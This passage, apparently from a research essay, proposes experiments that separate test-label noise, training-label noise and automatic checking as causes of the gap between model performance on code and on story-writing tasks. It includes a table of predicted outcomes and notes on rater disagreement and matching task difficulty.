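A useful experiment would start with several copies of one model and change one condition at a time. Short programs are a good objective task because software can test them and people can also judge them by reading. Short stories could be the subjective task. Both tasks would need the same number of training examples.

| Change | Result if test noise matters most | Result if training noise matters most | Result if automatic checking matters most |
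|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the story model against 25 people per pair instead of one | Score rises towards the code score | Large gap remains | Large gap remains |
| Train the code model on labels as divided as the story labels, but test it on clean ones | Little change | Score falls towards the story score | Little change if the model can still use the checker on new attempts |
| Give the code model clean labels for a fixed set of programs, but no checker for new attempts | Little change | Little change | Score falls towards the story score |

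The divided code labels should come from people who read the programs without running them. Randomly flipping labels would be easier, but it would leave out mistakes that raters share, such as trusting a program because it looks tidy. For the stories, the majority vote of the larger panel of 25 people is easier to predict than one person's choice, so the researchers would have to compare each score with the highest score achievable on that kind of label.

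Another test could remove disagreement between people without making the stories any less subjective. Researchers would train and test a model on one person's choices, then repeat this with other people. If conflicting tastes are the main obstacle, each personal model should do much better than one trained on everyone's labels. They would also need each person to repeat some choices weeks later, because people often disagree with their own earlier labels and no model could be expected to predict those changes.

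Plesner and colleagues and Zhu and Kang have each carried out part of the code experiment, but none of the studies discussed here varies test noise, training noise and automatic checking together. Matching the difficulty of the two tasks would be the hardest part, because no common scale covers both a bug and a dull ending. Researchers could instead include easy and hard items in both tasks and see whether the gap persists at every level of difficulty. They would also need a starting model without extensive training on automatically checked code, or its advantage on programs would predate the experiment.
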